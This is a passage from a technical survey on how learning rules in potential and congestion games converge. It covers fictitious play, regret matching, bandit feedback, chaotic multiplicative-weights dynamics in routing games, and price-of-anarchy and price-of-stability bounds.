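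Panageas, Patris and colleagues (2023), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games*, designed a game in which these delays feed on one another. Both players receive the same payoff, so the payoff is itself a potential. With four strategies each, the payoffs are:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| **Row 2** | 0 | 6 | 7 | 0 |
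| **Row 3** | 0 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| **Row 4** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

From the lower left corner, the payoffs 1, 2, 3 and so on spiral inwards to 7, the only equilibrium. The players take turns switching strategies along this path, and each switch raises the payoff by 1. Ordinary best responses reach the equilibrium in six moves.

Players who choose the strategy with the highest total payoff so far are much slower. While play stays at payoff $k$, one player is waiting to switch to the strategy that gives $k+1$. During this wait, the other player's current strategy earns $k$ per round, and the strategy that player will need next would earn nothing. So when the first player switches, the other player's current strategy leads by at least $k$ times the length of the wait. The needed strategy then catches up by only 1 per round, so the next wait is at least $k$ times as long. If each player has $m$ strategies,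 the path has $2m-1$ payoffs, and the waits grow like a factorial along it.

To turn this into a theorem about regularised rules, Anagnostides and colleagues had to deal with randomisation. Players who start by choosing uniformly at random would find the highest payoff almost at once, so a variant of the game has an extra row and column with negative payoffs that send them to the start of the spiral. A regularised player also keeps some probability on strategies that are behind, especially if its learning rate falls over time. With the rate $1/t^\alpha$, where $0\le\alpha<1$, this blurs only leads of order $t^\alpha$, while the leads in the game grow in proportion to $t$. The players therefore cannot skip any part of the path, and they need

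$$2^{\Omega(m\log m)}$$

rounds to reach an ε-Nash equilibrium, where ε shrinks only polynomially as $m$ grows. The result covers every regulariser that treats all strategies alike, including the one for multiplicative weights.

They also prove an upper bound for all no-regret rules if players update *lazily* and in turn. A player switches to the strategy its rule outputs only if the switch would earn at least ε more against the others' current strategies. Each switch raises the potential by at least ε, so there are at most $\Delta/\varepsilon$ switches.

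Between adoptions nothing changes, and the remaining question is how long that can last. Suppose some player could gain more than 2ε. Every proposal it turns down is then more than ε worse than a best response, so in each round of waiting the rule's regret rises by more than ε. Only credit from earlier rounds can offset this, and if payoffs lie between 0 and 1, that credit is at most 1 per round. The wait is therefore at most proportional to the length of play so far, divided by ε. For some constant $P$ that depends on the game, the total number of rounds is at most of order

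$$\Bigl(1+\frac P\varepsilon\Bigr)^{\Delta/\varepsilon}\le e^{P\Delta/\varepsilon^2},$$

which is $\exp(O(1/\varepsilon^2))$. With ε = 0.1 and $\Delta=1$, at most ten adoptions occur, but each can come about 22 times as late as the one before, and $22^{10}$ is about $2.7\times10^{13}$. The spiral has the same mechanism, with few changes and waits that grow in proportion to everything that came before.

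### Regret matching

In *regret matching*, which Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell introduced in 2000, a player keeps a running total $r[a]$ for each strategy $a$. Each round, the player adds the payoff $a$ would have earned and subtracts the expected payoff of the player's own mix. The player then chooses among the strategies with positive totals, with probabilities proportional to those totals. The rule has no step size to tune. A 2014 variant, *regret matching plus*, resets negative totals to zero after each round. Programs that beat professional poker players used rules from this family.

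The reset makes an exponential difference in potential games. Suppose a player's totals are −100 and 100, and each round the first strategy now earns 1 and the second earns 0. With regret matching, the player uses only the second strategy for 100 rounds, until the first strategy's total returns to zero. With the reset, the first total would start at zero, so the player would give that strategy some probability after one round.

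Anagnostides and colleagues use another version of the spiral game to show that regret matching can take $m^{\Omega(m)}$ rounds to reach a $1/(2m)$-Nash equilibrium, whether players update simultaneously or in turn. With some changes to the game, the exponential bound also holds when players start by choosing uniformly at random. Because regret matching always has low regret, the empirical distribution of play in these games comes within $\varepsilon$ of a coarse correlated equilibrium in $O(1/\varepsilon^2)$ rounds, but reaching an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium takes exponentially many rounds in $1/\varepsilon$.

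For the variant with resets, they prove a polynomial bound. Let $v[a]$ be the amount by which strategy $a$'s payoff exceeds the player's expected payoff in the current round, and let $r$ and $r'$ be the totals before and after the update. The player's probabilities are proportional to $r$, so $\sum_a r[a]v[a]=0$. If the others stand still, the update therefore raises the player's payoff by

$$\frac{\sum_a r'[a]\,v[a]}{\sum_a r'[a]}=\frac{\sum_a(r'[a]-r[a])\,v[a]}{\sum_a r'[a]} .$$

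No term in the last numerator is negative, because totals rise for strategies with positive $v$ and never rise for those with negative $v$. The best strategy's total rises by exactly $v[a]$, which is the player's possible gain $g$, so the payoff increases by at least $g^2/\sum_a r'[a]$. Without resets, this step fails for a strategy whose total is below zero, because raising that total has no effect until it becomes positive.

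Now let players update in turn, and only when they could gain more than ε. The totals of a player with $m$ strategies add up to at most $m\sqrt t$ after $t$ rounds, by the same calculation that proves low regret. As long as play has not reached an ε-Nash equilibrium, the potential rises by at least $\varepsilon^2/(m\sqrt t)$ in round $t$. Over $T$ rounds this adds up to at least $\varepsilon^2\sqrt T/m$, which cannot exceed $\Delta$. The players thus need at most

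$$1+\frac{(m\Delta)^2}{\varepsilon^4}$$

rounds. With ten strategies, $\Delta=1$ and ε = 0.1, that is about a million.

Low regret therefore helps players reach a Nash equilibrium here, although it is not enough by itself. The same sum would give a bound of order $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds if the totals stayed bounded, but only an exponential bound if they grew in proportion to $t$. Nobody knows whether the totals can grow like $\sqrt t$ in a potential game. Players can keep the totals bounded by multiplying them by $1-\gamma$ after each round, which lowers the limit to $1+m\Delta/(\varepsilon^2\sqrt\gamma)$ rounds, or about 10,000 in the example with $\gamma = 0.01$. Players who update simultaneously also converge, in order $1/\varepsilon^4$ rounds if they start with large enough totals. If they start with totals of zero, the proven bound is of order $1/\varepsilon^8$.

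### Fictitious play

*Fictitious play*, which George Brown proposed around 1950, is following the leader with no regulariser. Each player chooses the strategy that would have earned the most in total against the others' past choices. With two players, this is a best response to the opponent's average play so far. The rule does not guarantee low regret against an adversary, but Monderer and Shapley proved in 1996 that the average of past play converges to Nash equilibrium in every potential game.

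Their theorem gives no limit on how long this takes. Panageas and colleagues ran fictitious play on the game with four strategies, from the lower left corner:

| Round | Outcome from then on | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | row 4, column 1 | 1 |
| 2 | row 1, column 1 | 2 |
| 4 | row 1, column 4 | 3 |
| 11 | row 3, column 4 | 4 |
| 38 | row 3, column 2 | 5 |
| 174 | row 2, column 2 | 6 |
| 990 | row 2, column 3 | 7 |

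If we add one more turn to the spiral, so that each player has six strategies, the players first receive the highest payoff in round 4,577,014, whereas ordinary best responses would need ten moves. With $m$ strategies per player, the delay is at least of order $4^m\bigl((m/2-2)!\bigr)^4$, however players break ties. A uniformly random start is the bad corner with probability $1/m^2$, so the expected delay is still super-exponential. For small enough ε, every ε-Nash equilibrium puts nearly all probability on the end of the spiral, so the players don't reach a good enough approximation in the meantime.

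With more players, the path can be much longer. Anagnostides and colleagues consider $k$ players with two strategies each, whose $2^k$ outcomes form the corners of a $k$-dimensional cube. They use a *snake*, a path along the cube's edges that never returns to a corner next to one it has already left. All players receive the same payoff, which is the outcome's position on the snake, or zero if the outcome is not on it. At each position before the last, exactly one player can gain by switching, and that switch leads to the next position. Some snakes visit a fixed fraction of all corners, and fictitious play stays at position $j$ for at least $(j-1)!$ rounds. It can therefore take $2^{\Omega(2^k)}$ rounds, which is doubly exponential in the number of players. With seven players, the longest snake visits 51 of the 128 outcomes, and the delay exceeds $10^{62}$ rounds. If we rescale the payoffs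 to lie between 0 and 1, the result applies to ε of about $1/2^k$, so it does not rule out fast convergence to a rough approximation.

### Best response in continuous time

These delays seem to contradict a theorem about the continuous version of the same process. In continuous-time best-response dynamics, the players' mixed strategies $x$ move steadily towards a best response:

$$\dot x=\mathrm{BR}(x)-x .$$

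*On Best-Response Dynamics in Potential Games* (Swenson, Murray and Kar, 2017) proves that in almost every potential game, best-response dynamics converge to a pure equilibrium from almost every starting point, and that their distance from equilibrium at time $t$ is less than $c\,e^{-t}$ for some constant $c$.

Convergence is exponential once play is close to the pure equilibrium $x^*$. Every best response is then $x^*$ itself, so $\dot x=x^*-x$, and the distance to $x^*$ shrinks by a factor of $e$ per unit of time. It was harder to rule out convergence to mixed equilibria, where play can pause for an arbitrary length of time. Swenson and colleagues show that a path that approaches a mixed equilibrium must reach it in finite time, and that the dynamics cannot map a set of starting points with positive volume to a set with zero volume in finite time. Almost no starting point therefore leads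 to a mixed equilibrium.

Fictitious play takes ever smaller steps along this continuous path. If $x(n)$ is the average of the first $n$ choices, the next choice $a(n+1)$ changes it to

$$x(n+1)=x(n)+\frac1{n+1}\bigl(a(n+1)-x(n)\bigr),$$

which is a step of length $1/(n+1)$ in continuous time. After $N$ rounds, the elapsed time is about $1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1N$, or roughly $\ln N$. An error of $c\,e^{-t}$ in continuous time thus becomes an error of about $c/N$ after $N$ rounds.

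On this scale, the 990 rounds with four strategies take about 7 units of time, and the 4.6 million rounds with six strategies take about 15. A wait that multiplies the number of rounds by $k$ adds only $\ln k$ to the elapsed time, so the whole spiral takes time of order $m\log m$.

The constant $c$, which depends on the game and the starting point, accounts for the rest of the delay. On the larger spiral, play is still far from equilibrium after nearly 15 units of time, so $c$ must be in the millions. Swenson and colleagues note that even for games of a fixed size, $c$ can be arbitrarily large if the games are close enough to the exceptional ones that the theorem excludes. The exponential rate describes the final approach to equilibrium, and the lower bounds describe how long play can take to reach that stage.

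A randomised version, *smooth fictitious play*, has a similar guarantee. Players choose each strategy with a probability that rises exponentially with its expected payoff against past play. Swenson and Poor (2019), in *Smooth Fictitious Play in N × 2 Potential Games*, prove that it converges to the neighbourhood of a pure equilibrium with probability 1 in almost every potential game where each player has two strategies. The theorem also gives no bound on the number of rounds.

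### Players who see only their own payoffs

All the rules so far require players to know what each of their strategies would have earned, but a driver usually knows only how long today's trip took. Learning theorists call this limited information *bandit feedback*. With *semi-bandit feedback*, the driver also knows the delay on each road along the route.

Dadi and colleagues adapt projected gradient ascent to bandit feedback in congestion games by having players estimate the costs they don't observe. In the simplest case, a player who uses a resource with probability 0.1 and sees a cost of 3 records an estimate of 3/0.1 = 30. In rounds when the player doesn't use the resource, it records 0. These estimates average to the true cost of 3, but they vary widely when the probability is small, so players must keep trying options that currently look bad.

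Players need not try every strategy when their strategies overlap. Suppose a trip has two stages, with roads A and B for the first and C and D for the second. At given delays, the time for route BD equals the time for BC plus the time for AD minus the time for AC, so a player who has tried those three routes can estimate the fourth. In general, a player with $m$ resources can estimate all its strategies from at most $m$ of them, chosen so that combining the estimates doesn't magnify the errors much. Such a set is called a *barycentric spanner*. In each round, the player picks a random strategy from this set with small probability μ and otherwise follows the gradient rule.

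If everyone does this, the players come within ε of a Nash equilibrium after a number of rounds that grows as $1/\varepsilon^5$ and polynomially in the numbers of players and resources. Each player's regret over $T$ rounds is at most of order $T^{4/5}$, even if the others behave arbitrarily. According to Dadi and colleagues, an earlier rule for bandit feedback needed on the order of $1/\varepsilon^6$ rounds and had no known regret guarantee, while a rule for semi-bandit feedback already achieved $1/\varepsilon^5$.

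A rough argument explains the exponent. With exact gradients the rate is $1/\varepsilon^2$. Random errors with a fixed variance raise it to $1/\varepsilon^4$, because players must take smaller steps to average them out. Here the variance also grows like $1/\mu$, and μ must shrink to about ε so that random trials do not spoil the equilibrium, which adds another factor of $1/\varepsilon$.

The guarantee applies to the largest gain available to any player in a round, averaged over all rounds. If that average is 0.01, a round chosen at random is a 0.1-Nash equilibrium with probability at least 90%, but the last round might not be. With ten players, ten resources and ε = 0.1, the polynomial bound exceeds $10^{27}$ rounds even without its constant factors, so it is little help in estimating how long real drivers would take. Each round can take exponential time to compute in general, but takes only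 polynomial time in road networks without directed cycles.

Guarantees are harder to obtain when players' choices also change the conditions they face later, for instance when traffic wears down roads that drivers will use again. *Markov potential games* extend potential games to such settings. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (2026) notes that potential structure also helps learning converge in these games, but that bounds on convergence time remain much harder to prove when players learn independently from their own costs.

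The table compares the rules. "All payoffs" means players know what they would have earned from each of their strategies. The number of strategies per player is $m$ unless stated otherwise.

| Rule | Feedback | Guarantee | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best responses in turn, for gains above ε | All payoffs | Stops at an ε-Nash equilibrium | Fewer than $\Delta/\varepsilon$ moves |
| Projected gradient ascent, small steps | All payoffs | ε-Nash equilibrium in some round | Order $1/\varepsilon^2$ |
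| Multiplicative weights, small steps | All payoffs | Converges to Nash equilibria in almost every potential game | $2^{\Omega(m\log m)}$ in the worst case |
| Follow the regularised leader, small steps | All payoffs | Potential never falls | $2^{\Omega(m\log m)}$ in the worst case |
| Any no-regret rule, lazy and in turn | All payoffs | Reaches a 2ε-Nash equilibrium | At most $\exp(O(1/\varepsilon^2))$ |
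| Regret matching | All payoffs | Low regret | $m^{\Omega(m)}$ in the worst case |
| Regret matching plus, lazy and in turn | All payoffs | Reaches an ε-Nash equilibrium | At most $1+(m\Delta)^2/\varepsilon^4$ |
| Fictitious play, two players | Others' past choices | Average play converges to Nash equilibrium | At least order $4^m((m/2-2)!)^4$ in the worst case |
| Fictitious play, $k$ players with two strategies | Others' past choices | Average play converges to Nash equilibrium | $2^{\Omega(2^k)}$ in the worst case |
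| Continuous-time best response | Others' current strategies | Converges to a pure equilibrium from almost every start in almost every potential game | Distance below $c\,e^{-t}$, with $c$ unbounded across games |
| Bandit gradient rule in congestion games | Own total cost only | ε-Nash equilibrium on average over rounds | Order $1/\varepsilon^5$, times a polynomial in players and resources |

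## What happens when players move at once or in large steps?

In a potential game, two players who best-respond simultaneously can swap strategies forever and never converge. Learning rules with large steps can also oscillate or become chaotic, even in routing games whose equilibrium is optimal. Small enough steps restore convergence, but researchers disagree about whether real players would take them.

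### Simultaneous best responses

In the matching game, two players each receive 1 if they choose the same action, A or B, and 0 otherwise. Suppose player 1 starts on A and player 2 on B. If both switch to a best response at the same time, player 1 moves to B and player 2 to A, so they still don't match. In the next round they swap back, and so on forever. Both earn 0 in every round, although both would earn 1 if only one of them switched.

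The common payoff is a potential for this game, but a potential tracks a player's gain only while the others stand still. When both players switch,

$$\Phi(s_1',s_2')-\Phi(s_1,s_2)=\bigl[\Phi(s_1',s_2)-\Phi(s_1,s_2)\bigr]+\bigl[\Phi(s_1',s_2')-\Phi(s_1',s_2)\bigr].$$

The first bracket is the gain player 1 expected. The second is the effect of player 2's switch after player 1 has moved, which can differ from the gain player 2 expected. Here the brackets are 1 and −1.

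Small steps avoid this problem. If each player shifts only a probability $h$ to the other strategy, the potential rises from 0 to $2h(1-h)=2h-2h^2$. Each player expects to gain $h$, but interference between their moves subtracts $2h^2$ from the total, which is negligible when $h$ is small but cancels the whole gain when $h=1$. This is why projected gradient ascent converges with small steps even though all players update at once.

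When two players best-respond simultaneously, their choices form two separate sequences of ordinary best responses. In one, player 1's choice in round 1 is a best response to player 2's choice in round 0, player 2's choice in round 2 is a best response to that, and so on. The other starts with player 2's choice in round 1. In a finite potential game without ties, each sequence ends at a pure equilibrium. If the two equilibria differ, play alternates between two strategy pairs, each combining one player's strategy from one equilibrium with the other player's strategy from the other. In the matching game, the sequences end at (A, A) and (B, B), and the players alternate between (A, B) and (B, A).

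### Random potential games

When two players have many strategies, the two sequences usually end at different equilibria. *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games* proves that if the potential of each outcome is an independent random draw, play enters a cycle of length two within $\ln\varepsilon/\ln(3/4)$ rounds with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, provided the number of strategies is large enough. For ε = 1%, that is about 16 rounds. From each outcome in the cycle, either equilibrium can be reached by one player switching strategy, so if one player kept the same strategy for a round while the other switched, play would reach an equilibrium and stop.

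With three players, play does not split into separate sequences, because each player responds to two others. Simulations suggest that it usually reaches an equilibrium. The simulations used payoffs drawn from a normal distribution, with the same correlation between any two players' payoffs, so a correlation of 1 gives a potential game. In 1,000 three-player games with 50 strategies each, play very often reached an equilibrium when the correlation was high, and did so in fewer than 100 rounds when the correlation was at least 0.9. Games with 100 strategies or four players gave similar results. By contrast, two-player games with 50 strategies ended in a two-cycle at least 90% of the time for correlations of 0.9 or more.

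Nobody has proved the result for three players, but a rough estimate is consistent with it. When each player has $m$ strategies, about one outcome in $3m$ is an equilibrium. If each round led to an essentially random outcome, play would reach an equilibrium in on the order of $m$ rounds. Returning to an earlier outcome and starting to cycle would take on the order of $m^{3/2}$ rounds, so for large $m$ play would usually reach an equilibrium first.

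The simulations also compared best responses with *softmax policy gradient*. In this method, each player scores every strategy, chooses strategies with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of their scores, and adjusts the scores in the direction that raises its expected payoff. In three-player games with correlations of at least 0.85, simultaneous best responses converged about a thousand times faster than the gradient method. The gradient method ended at equilibria with slightly higher payoffs, but it often took several thousand rounds, and players earned much less along the way.

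These results depend on payoffs being unrelated from one outcome to the next. In structured games, play can cycle even with many players. For example, if 100 drivers start on the same road, with an identical road empty, and respond simultaneously, they all move to the empty road, then all move back, and never settle.

### Two forms of multiplicative weights

Learners who randomise can overshoot in the same way. Multiplicative weights has two forms that are nearly identical when $\varepsilon$ is small. After a round in which a strategy would have had cost $C$, the linear form multiplies its probability by $1-\varepsilon C$ and the exponential form multiplies it by $(1-\varepsilon)^C$. Both then rescale the probabilities to sum to 1. The exponential form is Hedge with learning rate $\eta=\ln\frac1{1-\varepsilon}$.

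*Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* proves that the linear form of multiplicative weights lowers the expected potential in every round until it reaches a fixed point. This holds in every congestion game, even if all players update at once and each uses a different constant ε, as long as $1-\varepsilon C$ stays positive for every possible cost $C$. If all strategies start with positive probability and the fixed points are isolated, play converges to a Nash equilibrium.

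The proof uses Baum and Eagon's inequality for polynomials with nonnegative coefficients. If we multiply each probability by the polynomial's derivative with respect to it and then rescale, the polynomial's value rises. The proof applies this to a constant minus the expected potential, written as a suitable polynomial. The derivative is then $1/\varepsilon-C$, so multiplying and rescaling gives exactly the linear form. The condition on ε keeps the coefficients nonnegative, and it requires the step, though constant, to be small enough for the largest possible cost.

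The exponential form can fail in a game with two players and two resources, each of which costs half its load. Suppose both players use the first resource with the same probability $x$, and $\varepsilon=1-e^{-10}$. Each round then multiplies the odds $x/(1-x)$ by $e^{5-10x}$. Starting from 0.4, $x$ takes the values

$$0.40,\;0.64,\;0.30,\;0.76,\;0.19,\;0.84,\;0.15,\;0.85,\dots$$

and settles into alternating between about 0.145 and 0.855. With the same ε, the linear form moves from 0.4 to 0.49998 in one round.

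If the costs are instead 0.25 and 0.35 times the load and $\varepsilon=1-e^{-40}$, the odds are multiplied by $e^{18-24x}$. The equilibrium is $x=0.75$, but there is also a cycle of length three, from about 0.42 to 0.999 to 0.83 and back. Li and Yorke proved that a continuous one-dimensional map with such a cycle has cycles of every length. It also has an uncountable set of starting points such that the paths from any two of them come arbitrarily close together and move apart again infinitely often, which is called *Li–Yorke chaos*. Typical starting points need not behave this way, because a stable cycle may still attract most of them.

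Both examples use extreme steps. In the first, one extra unit of cost divides a strategy's weight by about 22,000. The players must also start with identical probabilities. If one starts at 0.40 and the other at 0.41, the difference grows, and after five rounds each uses a different resource with probability above 99%, which is close to a pure equilibrium.

### Routing games as demand grows

Large populations remove both of these limitations. Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The route to chaos in routing games*, study nonatomic routing, with a total demand of $N$ made up of negligibly small drivers. The drivers choose between two roads whose costs are proportional to their loads. Let $x$ be the fraction on the first road and $b$ its value at equilibrium. If the two constants of proportionality add up to 1, the exponential form multiplies the odds by

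$$e^{-a(x-b)},\qquad a=N\ln\frac1{1-\varepsilon}\approx\varepsilon N .$$

Only the product of ε and $N$ matters, so a population with a small ε behaves like a smaller one that takes large steps.

Near equilibrium, each round multiplies the distance $x-b$ by $1-ab(1-b)$. For identical roads, $b=1/2$ and this factor is $1-a/4$. At $a=4$ the drivers correct a small imbalance in one round, and at $a=8$ they turn it into an equal imbalance on the other road. With identical roads, play converges from every start with $0<x<1$ if $a\le8$. If $a>8$, it ends in a two-cycle from almost every start. With ε = 1%, $a=8$ corresponds to a demand of about 796. If the roads differ, Li–Yorke chaos appears once demand is high enough.

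The average of $x$ over time still converges to $b$. The logarithm of the odds changes by $-a(x-b)$ in each round but stays bounded, so the differences $x-b$ must average out to zero. Costs do not average out in the same way. Chotibut and colleagues show that the average total cost, divided by the minimum, is

$$1+\frac{V}{b(1-b)},$$

where $V$ is the long-run average of $(x-b)^2$. For identical roads, this ratio is about 1.5 at $a=10$ and 1.97 at $a=20$, and it approaches 2 as $a$ grows, because nearly everyone is then on the same road in each round. The equilibrium itself is optimal, so the price of anarchy of this game is 1.

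### Steeper costs

The oscillation can add much more delay when delays rise steeply with load. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* considers two identical roads where a load of $y$ delays each driver by $y^p$. The effective step is now $a=N^p\ln\frac1{1-\varepsilon}$. The equilibrium is unstable when $a>2^{p+1}/p$, and almost every starting point then leads to a two-cycle. As $a$ grows, the average delay approaches $2^p$ times the minimum. This is the ratio of the delay when everyone takes one road, $N^p$, to the delay when traffic splits evenly, $(N/2)^p$.

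Equilibria have far lower costs. According to *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017), the price of anarchy in nonatomic routing is at most 4/3 for affine costs and of order $p/\ln p$ for polynomials of degree $p$. The worst case is a network with two roads, one with a constant cost of 1 and the other with a cost of $x^p$ when a fraction $x$ of the traffic uses it. At equilibrium everyone takes the second road and incurs a cost of 1, although splitting the traffic between the roads would lower the average cost.

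| Degree $p$ | Worst equilibrium, relative to minimum cost | Oscillation with very large steps, relative to minimum cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.63 | 4 |
| 4 | 2.15 | 16 |
| 10 | 3.51 | 1,024 |

The oscillation can approach these values without enormous steps. For $p=4$ the threshold is $a=8$, and just above it the fraction on the first road alternates between about 0.03 and 0.97, which gives 14 times the minimum cost. Below the threshold, the theorem guarantees convergence only from starts near the equilibrium. With $a=7.5$ and a start at $x=0.1$, for example, the map ends up alternating between about 0.04 and 0.96.

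Projected gradient rules can overshoot too. In another example from *Paradoxes*, the second road always costs 2/3, while the first costs $\frac23x$ up to $x=0.7$ and rises with slope 5 beyond that. With step size 1, the fraction on the first road cycles from 0.1 to 0.7 to 0.9 and back to 0.1, and this three-round cycle implies Li–Yorke chaos here as well. With step size 1/5, the reciprocal of the steepest slope, play starting at 0.1 reaches the equilibrium at 0.74 in nine rounds.

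### Which step sizes are realistic?

None of these examples contradicts the smoothness guarantee for no-regret play, because the players' regret does not vanish. On the two identical roads with linear costs and $a=10$, each driver's average cost is about $0.376N$ per round, but it would be only $0.25N$ if that driver stayed on one road.

Using smaller steps when the largest possible cost is higher restores convergence. In *Routing in an Uncertain World*, Vu, Antonakopoulos and Mertikopoulos (2022) give a bound for exponential weights under which the average flow over $T$ rounds approaches equilibrium at a rate of $1/\sqrt T$, if the learning rate is inversely proportional to both the largest possible cost and $\sqrt T$. They also note that badly chosen learning rates can lead to chaos.

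Chotibut and colleagues object that this convergence may take too long to matter. Regret looks small when we divide all costs by the cost of the worst possible traffic jam, but only because that unit is huge. For two identical roads with costs of degree $p$, Hedge's general regret bound guarantees an average regret below 10% of the equilibrium cost only after about $35\times4^p$ rounds. With one round per day, that is about 24 years for $p=4$ and 100,000 years for $p=10$.

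However, these figures come from a bound that holds against any adversary, and actual play can converge much faster. For $p=4$ and $a=4$, the fraction on the first road goes from 0.1 to 0.605 to 0.497 in two rounds. *Paradoxes* acknowledges that such a well-chosen step exists but argues that independent drivers could not find it, since they would need to know the total demand and how steeply costs rise. The step is also sensitive to changes in demand. If demand rises by 20% and ε stays the same, $a$ increases from 4 to 8.3, which is above the threshold.

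A central planner can avoid this problem. Vu and colleagues design a rule for a navigation service that chooses routes for all traffic. The rule adjusts its learning rate to the costs it observes and needs no advance knowledge of demand or delays. The flow that drivers follow, and not just its average, converges at a rate of $1/T^2$ if costs are fixed and $1/\sqrt T$ if weather or accidents make them random. This does not show that drivers who learn separately would adjust their steps in the same way.

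Chotibut and colleagues consider ever-smaller steps an artificial model of people, because it implies that they eventually almost stop learning. They add that shrinking steps do not help if demand grows fast enough. With $\varepsilon=1/\sqrt n$ in round $n$, demand that grows in proportion to $\sqrt n$ can keep play chaotic for ever. They also cite simulations in which 20 devices chose among three wireless networks, and standard learning rules failed to settle and did worse than simple greedy ones. The original study attributes these results to slow stabilisation, so they are better evidence of long delays than of oscillation from large steps.

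How strongly drivers react to delays is an empirical question, which could be studied by measuring how a difference in delay on one day changes their route choices the next. Suppose each of two identical roads takes 40 minutes longer when everyone uses it than when it is empty, and delay rises linearly with traffic. The equilibrium becomes unstable if a ten-minute difference between the roads on one day changes drivers' odds of choosing a road by a factor of more than about 2.7 the next day. A reaction that strong is not implausible, but the calculation assumes that all drivers reconsider their routes every day and respond equally strongly.

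## Which equilibrium is reached, and how good is it?

The equilibrium reached depends on where play starts, who moves when and how random the players' choices are. The price of anarchy measures the worst equilibrium, so the typical outcome can be much better. In affine congestion games, the worst equilibrium can have a total cost 2.5 times the minimum, but the equilibrium with the lowest potential has a total cost at most 1.58 times the minimum. Noisy best responses favour the lowest potential in the long run, although they may take extremely long to reach it.

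### The equilibrium with the lowest potential

The *price of stability* is the cost of the best equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. In the three-player game it is 1, because the outcome in which every player chooses short, which has the lowest total cost, is an equilibrium. The price of anarchy in that game is 5/2. The best equilibrium is usually hard to describe, so most proofs bound the cost of an outcome that minimises the potential.

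Let $s$ minimise the potential and let $s^*$ have the lowest total cost. For affine costs, the total cost is always between one and two times the potential, as we saw earlier, so

$$C(s)\le2\Phi(s)\le2\Phi(s^*)\le2C(s^*).$$

Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Spirakis (2008), in *On the performance of approximate equilibria in congestion games*, obtain a better factor for the same outcome by also using the fact that it is an equilibrium. If every resource's cost equals its load, the two conditions are

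$$\sum_e(x_e^2+x_e)\le\sum_e\bigl((x_e^*)^2+x_e^*\bigr)\quad\text{and}\quad\sum_ex_e^2\le\sum_ex_e^*(x_e+1).$$

Averaging them with weights of about 0.464 and 0.536, and applying another inequality between whole numbers, gives $C(s)\le0.072\,C(s)+1.464\,C(s^*)$. The factor is then $1+1/\sqrt3\approx1.577$.

No smaller factor is possible, even for the best equilibrium. In one version of their lower-bound game, 37 players must use a common resource whose cost equals its load. Another 100 players can each join them or stay away. For every ordered pair of these 100 players $i$ and $j$, there is a small resource that $i$ uses when joining and $j$ uses when staying away, and its cost is half its load. Staying away also requires a private resource that costs slightly more than 87.5. Joining therefore costs a player slightly less than staying away, whatever the others do, so the only equilibrium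 is for all 100 to join. Each of them then has a cost of 186.5. If they all stayed away, each would have a cost of about 137, and the total cost over all players would be lower by a factor of 1.57.

*Tight Inefficiency Bounds for Perception-Parameterized Affine Congestion Games* (2017) gives a more general formula for players whose perceived costs differ from the true ones. The formula reduces to $1+1/\sqrt3$ when perceived and true costs are the same.

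Better bounds hold when the players' strategy sets have more structure. *Potential Function Minimizers of Combinatorial Congestion Games* (Kleer and Schäfer, 2017) studies a class that includes matroid games and road networks where all players start from the same point. In these games, the potential minimiser costs at most 4/3 times the minimum for affine costs and about 1.63 times for quadratic costs. For polynomials of degree $d$, the factor grows like $d/\log d$, compared with about $d+1$ in general congestion games. The paper also gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the minimiser, so a planner could recommend it to the players, and none would gain by deviating alone. Such an algorithm is unlikely to exist for general congestion games, because the minimiser is a pure equilibrium and finding any pure equilibrium is PLS-complete.

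### Why worst-case equilibria are fragile

In the worst equilibrium of the three-player game, every player chooses long but is indifferent between long and short. If one player switches to short for no gain, best responses then lead the others to switch too. The game reaches its best outcome, in which every player chooses short.

Hill, Collins and Brown (2026) prove in *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* that every worst case has this indifference. For affine costs, the result follows from the three-line smoothness proof. If an equilibrium $s$ has exactly 5/2 times the minimum cost, every inequality in that proof must be an equality. One of these inequalities is the sum of the equilibrium conditions $C_i(s)\le C_i(s_i^*,s_{-i})$ over all players, so each condition must hold with equality, which means that each player is indifferent between its equilibrium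 strategy and its strategy in the optimal outcome. They use linear programming to extend the result to other cost functions and to games with tolls that depend only on the resource and its load.

Players who strictly prefer their equilibrium strategies must be at a better equilibrium. Let $S$ be the total increase in cost if each player switched alone to its part of $s^*$, as a fraction of $C(s)$. Smoothness gives $(1+S)\,C(s)\le\lambda C(s^*)+\mu C(s)$, and so

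$$C(s)\le\frac{\lambda}{1-\mu+S}\,C(s^*).$$

For affine costs and $S=10\%$, the factor falls from 2.5 to 2.17. The linear program of Hill and colleagues gives even lower factors for some values of $S$.

Worst-case equilibria are also unstable when players learn gradually. Let $p_i$ be the probability that player $i$ of the three-player game plays short. The expected potential is

$$\Phi=12-2(p_1p_2+p_1p_3+p_2p_3).$$

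Player 1 saves $2(p_2+p_3)$ on average by playing short instead of long, so short is strictly better unless both other players are certain to play long. Selfish moves lower the potential, but the equilibrium where everyone plays long is a maximum of it. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* proves that learning rules that steadily lower the potential move away from this equilibrium if every player starts with some probability on both strategies.

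It also shows that the equilibria in the standard worst-case examples are *strict saddles*, points where the potential is flat to first order but curves downwards in some direction. The potential is flat there because the players are indifferent. It is also linear in each player's own probabilities, so its curvatures in perpendicular directions add up to zero, and unless all are zero, at least one is negative. In the three-player game, the curvature is −4 in the direction where all three $p_i$ rise together and 2 in two directions where some rise and others fall. When every player chooses long, no $p_i$ can fall, so the potential falls or stays level in every possible direction. In a standard four-player example, the worst equilibrium is a saddle between the best equilibrium and the most congested outcomes. Play that comes near it slows down and then moves on to the best equilibrium.

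### What worst-case bounds still guarantee

The price-of-anarchy bound holds for every starting outcome, order of moves and tie-breaking rule, so it also covers the case where all players start by playing "long" and switch only if they gain by it.

Adding 0.1 to each player's cost of playing short also makes the bad equilibrium strict. When everyone plays long, each player's cost is 5 and would rise to 5.1 if that player alone switched. The total cost is still 15 and the minimum is 6.3, a ratio of 2.38.

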